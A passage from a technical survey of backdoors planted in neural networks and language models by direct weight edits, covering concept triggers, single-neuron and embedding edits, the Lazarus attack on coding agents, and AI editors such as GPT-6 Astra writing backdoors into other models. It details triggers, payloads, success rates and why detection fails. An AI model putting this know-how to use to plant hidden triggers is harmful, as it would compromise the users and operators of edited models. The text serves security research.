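These results come from two models that were already old in 2024, and the method has worked less well on newer ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried it on three base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 4 billion weights. Across two tasks, success rates ranged from 0% to 40%, and were below 2% for three of the six model-task pairs. They suggest that later layers dilute a local edit in newer models because these models are deeper, but they did not test this.

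The re-test is weak evidence that newer models resist calculated edits in general. It edited two layers, whereas the original edited three. Some of the models could barely do the tasks, including the one with the highest success rate (40%), which sorted only 32% of news articles correctly into four topics. AlphaEdit, which uses closely related algebra, inserted facts successfully into small Llama and Qwen models. The low success rates may therefore come from the difficulty of moving from facts to backdoors, where the editor has to find keys that hold across contexts, or from settings that nobody had adjusted for the new models. The re-test does show that BadEdit's near-perfect results do not automatically carry over to newer models.

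An edit's success also depends on the behaviour it is meant to implant. BadEdit mostly produces a short, fixed answer. Forcing an opening phrase often fails to produce a behaviour that lasts through a long reply, because the model soon returns to its usual behaviour. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) had more success with edits that shift an internal direction.

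### Concepts as triggers

A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a particular string. Earlier edits tied single words to fixed outputs, but in *Concept-ROT*, Grimes and colleagues (2025) edited safety-trained models so that any text about a chosen concept, such as computer science or ancient civilisations, triggers the backdoor. The model then answers harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

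A concept can serve as a trigger if texts about it share a component that the row vector can pick out. Varying contexts then help the editor, because the edit only has to detect what many different texts have in common, rather than recognise one string in every setting. Concept triggers are less precise, however, because subjects have no sharp borders. A text on the history of mathematics might activate a trigger meant for ancient civilisations, and it is unclear what should count as leakage for such a trigger.

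A concept also turns up in ordinary use far more often than a rare string, which should make the backdoor easier to notice. In *Concept-ROT*, however, the behaviour shows only when the concept and a harmful request occur together, and standard benchmarks seldom combine the two. The trigger is also hard to search for, because methods that reconstruct triggers token by token are designed to find a fixed string. Reese and colleagues list abstract concepts among the triggers that they say make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

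## Rewriting a few neurons or a single word vector

A rank-one edit takes few numbers to specify but usually changes every entry of a matrix. Other edits replace a handful of neurons, or the vector for a single word, and leave almost every weight in the model unchanged. A rank-one change to the down projection is linear, so an input that half matches the key receives half the shift. A rewritten neuron, however, applies an activation function between its input and output, so a half match can leave it inactive.

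### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

Early edits of this kind targeted networks that label images. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed the weights of trained classifiers without retraining them or using the original training data. After the edit, a small pattern in the image, such as a checkerboard in one corner, made the network output a fixed label.

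A trained network contains spare neurons that respond to arbitrary patterns but hardly influence the result. Hong and colleagues looked for them by switching off one neuron at a time and checking accuracy on about 100 samples. They then altered weights so that the trigger strongly activated some of these neurons, which in turn raised the score of the chosen label.

Across four image datasets, the backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 50 images were enough to reach a 100% success rate, while poisoning the training data took at least 1,000 examples to do as well. The edits used 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, which is not especially small, but they showed that little-used parts of a trained network can be turned into a backdoor.

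### One row of the embedding table

A text model keeps a table with one vector, or embedding, for each vocabulary entry. It reads a row only when that entry occurs in the text, so an edit to one row can affect only text that contains the entry. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced a single row in classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer from Google. The row belonged to a rare string of letters, which served as the trigger, and held 768 of the roughly 110 million weights in the version of BERT they used.

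If the trigger is absent, the edited classifier performs exactly the same calculation as the original. Unlike the guarantee for the null-space edits described earlier, this one does not depend on an assumption about how well the model separates different inputs.

Yang and colleagues did not need examples of the classifier's task either. Using only general encyclopedia text, they reached success rates of 100% on short film reviews, 98.6% on long ones and 99.9% on Amazon product reviews. Accuracy on the short reviews stayed at 92.55%, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same unrelated text reduced it to 62.39%. On the long reviews, accuracy fell from 93.58% to 93.57%. The edit cannot affect a review without the trigger, so the difference must come from reviews that happen to contain it.

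The new vector still has to outweigh the rest of the text. A vector fitted on short film reviews worked on only 73.1% of the longer Amazon reviews. The trigger is also easy to search for because it is a single vocabulary entry. Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word into a few test sentences and looking for one that makes the model give them all the same label. There are at most tens of thousands of words to try, far fewer than the candidates for Khilar's four-token trigger.

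The exact guarantee does not always hold for models that generate text, because some of them also use the same table to turn the final vector into token scores. Changing a token's row in these models also changes its score in every context.

### One neuron for one prompt

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) changed a model's answer to a single prompt by editing one neuron. They wanted to correct known false answers, but an attacker can use the same edit to choose the answer. The edit replaces one row of a matrix that reads from the residual stream and one column of the matrix that writes to it. The row detects the prompt, and the column supplies a vector that leads to the new answer. In Llama 3 8B, the row and column have 4,096 weights each, so the edit changes 8,192 weights, or about one in a million.

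The detector works because the model normalises vectors before they enter the layer, which places them on a stretched sphere. After undoing the stretching, let τ be the unit vector for the chosen prompt and x the unit vector for any other. The detector responds when

x · τ > 1 − θ

for some small threshold θ. If θ is 0.01, x has to lie within about 8 degrees of τ. For vectors further away, the switch receives a negative number, and with enough scaling its output is close to zero.

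How often an unrelated prompt falls inside this small region depends on how widely the model spreads its prompts over the sphere. Sutton and colleagues measure the spread by an intrinsic dimension. For two prompts drawn at random, with vectors x and y, it is

n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P[(x − y) · y ≥ δ]

The dimension is high if two random prompts rarely come close to each other. The formula is calibrated so that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n(0) = d. Sutton and colleagues prove that a randomly drawn prompt activates the detector with probability at most

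2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n taken at δ = 2θ(θ − 2)

The bound follows from a short geometric argument. If two random prompts x and y both activate the detector, both lie near τ and therefore near each other, with x · y ≥ 2(1 − θ)² − 1, or equivalently (x − y) · y ≥ 2θ(θ − 2). The probability that both activate it is the square of the probability that one does, and it is at most the probability that two random prompts are this close, which is 2^(−(1 + n)). Taking the square root gives the bound.

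With an intrinsic dimension of 20, at most about one prompt in 1,450 activates the detector, and with a dimension of 40 the limit falls to about one in 1.5 million. The dimension is usually far below the model's width. It is low in early layers and highest about halfway through the model, so the theory predicts that middle layers are the best place for such an edit.

Sutton and colleagues found results consistent with this prediction in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. They made 1,000 edits, one at a time, from each of two collections of factual prompts. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collections activated the detector.

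The bound applies to prompts drawn from a particular population, so a reassuring figure for Wikipedia text is weak evidence about near-copies of the trigger. Sutton and colleagues tested some near-copies separately and found that when the trigger was a misspelt version of a prompt, other misspellings of the same prompt seldom activated the detector.

Installing a new neuron means deleting an old one. Sutton and colleagues overwrote the neuron whose reading weights were smallest, and in later layers this deletion caused most of the change in the model's predictions. They also tried adding a separate block that holds thousands of corrections. This avoids the deletion but changes the model's architecture, which anyone comparing the edited model's file with the original would notice.

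A single detector is also limited by its precision, because it responds only at the last token of one prompt. A trigger that has to work anywhere in a text therefore causes the same difficulty as it does for rank-one edits.

### Dormant neurons

On 10 November 2026, Microsoft Research announced Lazarus, the method described in *Lazare, veni foras*. Lazarus targets AI agents, models that run commands and read the results. It rewrites a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer so that a trigger in the agent's context makes the model write a fixed sequence of tokens. The core idea came from Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic.

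Lazarus overwrites dormant neurons because deleting them does less damage to the model. *Lazare, veni foras* defines a neuron as dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Small weights or low activity are not enough to make a neuron dormant. The test holds the gates of a chosen set of neurons at zero and measures the average KL divergence from the original predictions. If the average is at most κ, the set is κ-dormant. The test covers the whole set at once because several small effects can add up.

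The Microsoft researchers found far more dormant neurons than they needed. They could switch off 128 at once in models with 8 billion and 27 billion weights while keeping the average KL below 0.001. A standard inequality then limits the average total variation distance to √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities.

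Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the text used to measure it. A neuron that does nothing during short questions might matter in a long terminal session, so the test needs a broad sample of ordinary text.

### One neuron per token

In the last layer, the fixed vector that a neuron writes acts almost directly on the token scores, so an editor can change that vector to raise the score of a particular token. No later layer can carry the neuron's output to other positions, so the neuron affects later steps only through the token the model generates.

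Lazarus therefore uses a chain of neurons, one for each payload token. The first neuron responds to the trigger and promotes the first token. Once that token is part of the text, a second neuron responds to the trigger followed by the first token and promotes the second token. The single neuron in Sutton and colleagues' edits can steer an answer of several tokens because it sits in an earlier layer, where attention can still carry its effect to later tokens.

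*Lazare, veni foras* proves that P neurons suffice under two conditions. First, the vectors h₁ to h_P that enter the layer at the P steps must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each step then has a direction whose dot product with the entering vector is positive at that step and negative at all the others. Second, each payload token must have some residual-stream vector that gives it the highest score.

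The proof uses the same direction for both of the neuron's readers, gₙ and uₙ. If the input's dot product with each reader is z, the activation is z × SiLU(z), which is about 24.8 at z = 5 and 0.17 at z = −5. Doubling the readers' length doubles z, so these activations become about 100 and 0.005. Longer readers therefore separate the right step from the wrong ones more sharply, and a long enough writer dₙ then raises the chosen token's logit above those of its competitors.

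P neurons are enough, but fewer may work. The theorem's lower limit needs the extra assumption that every successful edit writes P independent vectors, and some payloads may not require that.

At a width of 4,096, which is typical of an 8-billion-weight model, seven neurons contain 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights, or about one in 93,000. But the edit can change those weights a great deal, and detectors can look for the resulting outliers.

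### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem also limits the effect on ordinary text, provided that the layer's inputs can be separated. For each payload step p there must be a direction u and a margin ρ > 0 such that

u · h_p ≥ ρ

u · h ≤ −ρ for every ordinary input h and every other payload step

If such directions exist, an edit can produce the payload while changing predictions on ordinary text by an average total variation distance of at most √(κ/2) + ε. The first term accounts for silencing the old neurons, and the second for adding the new ones, whose effect the editor can make as small as desired.

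This guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the editor has collected, so it does not rule out leakage on new text. It also holds only on average, so it allows large changes at a few positions.

Separation has to come from how the model represents the trigger, because high dimension alone does not ensure it. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane through the origin can split a few thousand points in almost any way if they are in general position, but the ordinary training text for the 8-billion-weight model supplied about 2.5 million positions.

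The researchers tested this assumption with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors. The probes distinguished triggered from untriggered contexts with more than 96% accuracy in all three models. This supports the assumption but does not prove it. The theorem requires error-free separation by a plane through the origin for every payload step, whereas the probes could use an offset and only had to detect the trigger. Some of their accuracy also came from the surrounding text, since probes given only the text before the trigger still did better than chance.

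The closed-form formula used in practice does not enforce the margin, and its results show why the margin matters. In the 8-billion-weight model, one edit computed this way produced an average KL of 2.8 on ordinary text, a larger change than swapping probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gates stayed slightly open on ordinary text, and the long output vectors amplified what came through. Further optimisation of the same neurons reduced the KL to 0.0022. Neither version wrote the payload when the trigger was absent, so a model can be badly disturbed even with no observed leakage.

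### Success with few neurons and few examples

The main tests used a harmless payload and two kinds of trigger, one in the user's request and one in text that appears while the agent works. These are the results for the second kind:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used for fitting | Attack success rate | Leakage observed | Average KL on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
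| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B has more than 12,000 neurons in the edited layer. Of its 23 examples, 7 had the trigger and 16 did not. The researchers used more data than these 23 examples, since they had already chosen the neurons using the full set of ordinary examples, and they selected the settings on a separate validation set.

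More data cut Nemotron's KL to about an eighth of its earlier value but hardly affected its success rate. In Qwen3.6-27B, where the KL was already low, more data raised the success rate.

The gap between the models does not show that the edit works less well on larger models, because Nemotron used the same agent software throughout, while Qwen's test included agent software absent from the fitting data. On validation data with familiar software, the Qwen edit succeeded 98.2% of the time. Its success rate on new tasks (84.8%) was about the same as on the whole test set, so unfamiliar software or instructions explain the drop from validation to test better than unfamiliar tasks do. A third model, Gemma-4-31B, reached validation success rates of 98.7% and 100% for the two triggers.

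In another experiment, success varied widely with the output format. Different agent programs require different syntax for the same command, so the researchers fitted one edit of 60 neurons to produce it in 15 formats. On new tasks, the edited Qwen model wrote the complete action correctly in 74.8% of cases for one of these formats and 26.2% for another. It succeeded in 22 of 55 cases (40%) for a format missing from the fitting data. Most failures in the weakest format had the right command but an error in the surrounding syntax.

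Nemotron's test also doesn't rule out leakage. It found none in 2,169 trajectories, or recorded runs, without the trigger, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. The sample mixed agent tasks with questions on mathematics, science and general facts. The researchers did not choose it to resemble the trigger, so the test provides little evidence about leakage on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

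### Scores on ordinary tasks

The researchers compared the original Qwen3.6-27B with two edited versions on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. None of the prompts contained the trigger.

| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in request | Edited, trigger in later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.67% | 57.50% | 60.42% |
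| AIME 2026 | 65.83% | 65.42% | 65.83% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.59% | 42.05% | 42.05% |

On Terminal-Bench, each model made one attempt at each of 88 tasks. The original solved 41 and each edited version solved 37. If the attempts were independent, two identical models would differ by at least four tasks over half the time. Using the same tasks for every model reduces this random variation, but one attempt per task is too few to tell by how much. With independent attempts, an experiment would need about 1,900 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

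The AIME scores come from eight answers to each of 30 problems a year. On the 2025 problems, the original model gave 148 correct answers out of 240, and the edited versions gave 138 and 145. Even if all 240 answers were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, slightly more than the largest drop.

The differences still suggest a small loss of ability, since five of the six scores after editing are lower than the original and the other is equal. But all six comparisons use the same original runs, so they are not independent evidence. The results make a collapse in ability very unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a loss of several points from no loss.

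The scores may also understate any damage the edit does to the model's general performance. Fitting the edit used data from 20 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 68 of the 89 tasks in the full Terminal-Bench set. Part of the fitting aimed to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary examples, so the model may have kept more of its performance on these tests than on others.

### Recorded contexts and free-running agents

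Most of the success rates come from recorded sessions of the unedited model. The researchers gave the edited model a recorded context and the correct payload tokens up to each point, then checked whether it scored the next payload token highest. If it does so at every step, the model will write the whole payload from that context when it always picks the top-scoring token. But agents often choose tokens with some randomness, and their earlier choices determine whether they meet the trigger. The agent software must also accept the output as a valid action.

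In a smaller test, the edited Nemotron model wrote freely from a recorded context, for at most two responses. It produced the payload in 98.9% of cases when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when the trigger was in later text. In tests of the later-text trigger, the payload also appeared in three of 2,169 cases without the trigger (about 0.14%), although the recorded contexts had shown no such cases.

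Free writing thus made little difference to success in the 8-billion-weight model. *Lazare, veni foras* reports no matching test for the two larger models, whose success may depend more on the agent software. Two responses are too few to show how often an agent on a long task would reach the trigger by itself, carry out the payload and continue working.

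## Weight edits written by language models

The core idea of Lazarus came from a coding agent, but Lazarus itself is a fixed editing procedure. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model (the editor) inspects the weights of another network (the target), decides what to change and writes the new values, all without gradient training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

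### Repairing a small model

In the experiment that drew the most attention, Astra changed 131,072 of the weights (0.016%) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. This raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Maier (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming* that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself and never reached an answer. The edit reduced this repetition but did not teach the model any mathematics. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, that model's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

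Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen and subtracted the average residual-stream vector of the productive texts from that of the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction u in which the residual stream moves when the model loops. Astra then changed what some neurons write in two of the layers:

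dₙ → dₙ − α (u · dₙ) u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, it writes five times its old amount in the opposite direction, which pushes the model out of the loop. Astra chose α = 6 for 64 neurons in each layer. The model's width is 1,024, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. Every column changes by a multiple of u, so the change to each matrix has rank one.

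### Understanding, recall or search

Takehi and colleagues say that Astra reads and writes weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the experiments used very different methods. Astra worked from the raw numbers without tools only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs, and for the Qwen edit it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of text.

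Much of the Qwen edit came from trial and error. According to Barry, Astra found the direction u in 15 minutes but spent about 8 hours and 28 of its runs choosing the neurons and the value of α. On practice problems, accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% with α = 1 on every neuron in the two layers, and to 55% with the final neurons and α. Accuracy was 12.5% with a random direction in place of u.

Barry replaced this search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear conditions. The edit adds (r · a) u to the layer's output, where a holds the neuron activations and r has one entry per neuron. The program looks for the r with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

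r · a ≤ −δ on looping text

|r · a| ≤ ε on productive text

where δ is the push the edit should give and ε the disturbance it may cause. With only eight neurons per layer, this edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Astra's edit was therefore about eight times as large as it needed to be. Barry also found that a steering vector, which acts as a constant bias, does the same job.

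Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction. But they credit Astra with one good decision, which was to use short texts it had invented. These gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own output did. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a capable human researcher could have done all of these tasks.

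If the result depends on search, it should vary from one attempt to the next, and it does. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra improve the same Qwen model's mathematics in three separate searches. All three edits altered the same matrix:

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
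| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The smallest edit, which changed a single neuron's output, worked best. In six of its 16 searches, which covered seven kinds of test, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. The edits Astra kept added at most about 3 points in a 9-billion-weight version of Qwen, which already did well on most of the tests.

Trial and error cannot explain the small networks that Astra wrote from scratch in a single reply, with no way to run them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's networks for the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. To check whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they asked it for networks that play mirrored or upside-down versions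 of Breakout, which they had made up. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra first designs a program and then translates it into weights. Two AI models independently turned one of the Breakout networks back into Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task that has no simple program. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for the same network when trained. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view from unpublished games. It also examines 21 language-task models from Singh and colleagues. The weights of these models were also written rather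 than trained, and 99% of them are exactly zero.

Language models are less reliable at describing the weights they read. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, but did not test whether it could edit them. Opus correctly identified which outputs of a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs stood for vehicles and which for animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the two groups but misnamed the classes within them, apparently because it remembered the usual order.

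*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) limits and records how often editors can run the target network, to separate analysis of the weights from trial and error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best editor scored 0.86 at writing networks from scratch but 0.57 at repairing existing ones. No editor's repair of a language model came close to one made by gradient training.

The evidence suggests that Astra does more than reproduce stored weights, but it relies on known techniques, works best when it can express the task as a program, and uses trial and error when it can. These limits matter less when implanting a backdoor than when improving a model generally, because a backdoor is already a simple if-then rule. The main difficulty is finding where in a trained network the trigger can be detected.

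### Backdoors written from the weights alone

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether editors can implant a backdoor without trial and error on the target network. Each of five editors received a network's weights and a written description of the behaviour. The editors had no examples of the task and could not run the network or compute gradients. The researchers tested the edited networks afterwards and did not give the editors the results.

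There were three targets: a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a larger one (ResNet-18) that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model that had to sort news articles into four topics. In the images the trigger was a white patch in one corner, and in the articles it was a word added at the end. The payload was always one fixed label. For the language model, this table shows the edits to a version that the researchers had first fine-tuned on news articles:

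| Editor | Digits: weights changed | Photographs: attack success / clean accuracy | News: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0 | 1.29% / 91.96% | 0.94% / 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% / 90.53% | 100% / 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% / 83.54% | 0.88% / 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% / 85.83% | 0.94% / 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% / 69.47% | 3.45% / 75.52% |
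| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% / 91.60% | 0.99% / 94.75% |

All five editors reached a 100% success rate on the digits, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99% each time. Astra needed to change only 6 of about 235,000 weights. The task probably made this easier, because handwritten digits sit in the middle of the image and the corner is nearly always black. Weights connected to the corner pixels therefore have almost no effect on ordinary images, much as the embedding of a rare word has no effect on text without that word.

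The edits did more damage with photographs, where a corner can contain anything. DeepSeek's successful edit changed the fewest weights, 29,769 compared with Astra's 83,407, but did the most harm. The edited network labelled 24.41% of ordinary photographs of other things as aeroplanes, the payload label.

Only Astra succeeded on the language model, reaching a 100% success rate by changing 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. It also reached 100% on the original model and a second fine-tuned version, changing 0.07% and 0.11% of their weights. Clean accuracy moved by less than one percentage point in all three cases. Sol changed 1.4 million weights and Hy4 changed 11.3 million, but neither affected the success rate.

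Astra got no feedback from the target, so its success here is stronger evidence of real analysis than the Qwen repair is. But Wang and colleagues do not have complete records of the editing attempts, so their results show what an editor can produce but not how often a request succeeds.

The study also provides little evidence about leakage. Its only test for false alarms used articles without the trigger word, so it is unclear how the edited model responds to similar words, or to the trigger word elsewhere in the article. Sol's notes from the editing suggest that position could matter. The question about the topic always follows the article, so a word added at the end is always the same distance from the point where the model answers.

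### Backdoors written with feedback

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the editors that had failed on the language model, test its edits. It succeeded in all 18 sessions. Feedback from these tests is the most obvious reason for the difference, although the targets, triggers and tasks also differed.

The targets were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B, which have about 0.8, 1.2 and 3 billion weights. Their task was to classify film reviews from IMDb or business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. The trigger was a single symbol placed directly after the word that prompts the answer. It was meant to make the model label positive reviews as negative without changing its labels for negative ones. Liu and colleagues measured the attack success rate on positive reviews only.

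They also tested each review in five versions that should not set off the backdoor. One was the unchanged review, and the other four were near-triggers:

- the symbol inside the review
- the symbol doubled
- the symbol followed by a full stop
- two symbols with a space between them

These controls rule out a crude backdoor that reacts to the symbol wherever it appears.

The editor had about 770 labelled reviews but no gradients, suggested layer or formula. In early trials it sometimes multiplied stored activations by stored weights, which let it preview an edit without using any of its limited test runs. Liu and colleagues therefore built a workspace that blocked this calculation, so the editor had to run the target to see an edit's effect. After each session, they loaded the saved weights in a fresh process and tested them on more than 4,000 new reviews from each site.

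The mean success rate was 99.2%, and the average session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. BadEdit needed only two to six minutes, but its researchers had already chosen the layers and derived the formula.

The first attempts were much less precise. They turned 67% to 90% of triggered positive reviews negative, depending on the model, but raised the error rate on the worst near-trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points. The editor then measured the activations the near-triggers produced and solved a system of linear equations to cancel its edit's response to them. After an average of 3.8 revisions, the increase was under 4 points. Many steps failed, including 171 of 436 calls to the algebra tool.

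In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor chose the last layer. Early layers represent the symbol almost identically regardless of the surrounding text, but by the last layer attention has added information about that text. In one session, the exact trigger stood out from the near-triggers by a factor of at most 5 in the first layer and 60 in the last. The one edit to a middle layer needed a relative norm of 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% for the other edits to the same model.

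The backdoors also worked on reviews from the site they were not fitted on, with a mean success rate of 97.6%. Edits fitted on the long and varied IMDb reviews stayed precise on Yelp, but those fitted on the shorter Yelp reviews became less precise on IMDb, where the error rate on the worst near-trigger rose by 8.75 to 10.50 points.

### A dense edit and a single neuron

The editor arrived at two kinds of edit, both familiar from human-designed methods. In 17 sessions it made low-rank changes to a whole down projection, and in one session it rewrote a single neuron. These are the two examples that Liu and colleagues describe in detail:

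| | Dense edit | Single-neuron edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Weights changed | 22.47 million | 6,144 |
| Share of the edited model | About 0.7% | 0.0005% |
| Numbers to specify it | 13,056 | 6,144 |
| Success on IMDb | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success on Yelp | 100% | 100% |

The dense edit is a rank-one update that changes nearly every entry of the matrix but has a relative norm of only 0.54%. The editor had to correct it several times. An early version made the model classify every positive review containing the trigger as negative, but it also made the model misclassify a third of the negative reviews that contained two separated symbols. A later version had the wrong sign and a success rate of zero. The editor then removed the part of the row vector that responded to text without the trigger, so the change had little effect on text that nearly matched the trigger.

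The single-neuron edit replaced the two input weight vectors and the output weight vector of one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The model has a width of 2,048, so the edit changed 6,144 weights, as in the earlier example of a rewritten neuron. The new gate stays nearly closed on ordinary reviews and on text that nearly matches the trigger, but opens on the exact trigger. It needed only one adjustment of scale.

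The single-neuron edit raised errors on the near-triggers by at most 0.05 percentage points and left the results on unchanged reviews the same. One dense edit to the same model raised errors on the doubled symbol by 11 points over the full set of Yelp reviews, although it had stayed within the 10-point limit on the 256 reviews used to approve it. This difference fits the advantage that a rewritten neuron has over a linear update on partial matches. But the single-neuron edit appeared in only one session, so it is unclear how often an editor could find one with such small side effects.

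### How opposite errors cancel

Liu and colleagues counted errors on positive and negative reviews separately because accuracy over both classes combined can hide a change. An edit that pushes the model slightly towards "negative" causes more mistakes on positive reviews but corrects some on negative ones.

This happened when they tested the Llama edits on unchanged reviews from the site not used for fitting. The error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Half of the reviews belong to each class, so accuracy changed by only

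−(0.73 − 0.55) / 2 = −0.09 points

In a set of about 4,090 reviews, there were roughly 15 new mistakes and 11 corrections, a net loss of 4 correct answers. An average of 46.5 predictions had changed, more than these figures show, because some changes also cancelled out within each class. Comparing only the overall accuracy would miss more than nine tenths of the changes, while comparing the old and new answers for each review would reveal them all.

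### Small models and short answers

Both backdoor studies used small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and simple tasks. The researchers took the highest-scoring of two or four possible labels as the answer, so the model did not have to write anything. A backdoor therefore only had to change which label scored highest at one position, whereas Lazarus had to produce a sequence of tokens in a form that agent software accepts.

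Liu and colleagues put their triggers directly before the answer, and Wang and colleagues put theirs at the end of the article, a fixed distance from the answer. These positions avoid much of the difficulty in BadEdit, where a trigger at a random position produces a different key in each context. Neither study shows that an AI editor can implant a trigger that works anywhere in a text or a behaviour that lasts through a long reply.

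*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to five models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights that process images as well as text. The editors, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, designed a barely visible change to the image as the trigger, and some edits altered as few as 0.0003% of the weights. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time when the target judged whether an image was safe, and 78% to 100% of the time when it read text in an image and the payload was a string the attacker chose. Each backdoor cost less than $30 in fees for the editor. Mythos's safety filter stopped its attempt on one target.

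## Low-rank adapters merged into the weights

Gradient training can also produce a low-rank edit. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and popular way to customise open models. It leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + AB

In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. For an input x, the adapter adds A(Bx) to the matrix's output, so B reduces x to 16 numbers and A turns these into a change in the output. Training software usually also multiplies AB by a fixed factor, which sets how strongly the adapter acts. At rank one, A is a single column and B is a single row, so AB has the same form as the v rᵀ of a ROME edit.

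In the example model of width 2,048, a rank-one adapter for one down projection has 10,240 trained numbers, the same number as any other rank-one update of that matrix. A rank-16 adapter has 163,840, about 1% of the number of weights in the matrix. Variants such as TinyLoRA train far fewer.

People usually share an adapter as a separate file. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. A user can load the two together or merge them by calculating W + AB once and saving the result. The merged checkpoint works without the adapter file and has the same size and layout as the original. Merging slightly changes nearly every entry of each adapted matrix, as a dense rank-one update does, and the low rank of the change is visible only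 after subtracting a reference checkpoint.

An adapter with few trained parameters can therefore change most of a model's weights. Wang and colleagues trained a poisoned adapter for comparison with Astra's backdoors, and it changed 96.66% of the weights in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Astra's edits reached the same success rate by changing at most 0.11%. An adapter trained on clean data changed 69.16%. This lower figure is probably more typical of adapters that cover only the layers, because the embedding table holds about 28% of this model's weights and the poisoned adapter could not have changed 96.66% of them without changing the table.

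### How many poisoned examples an adapter needs

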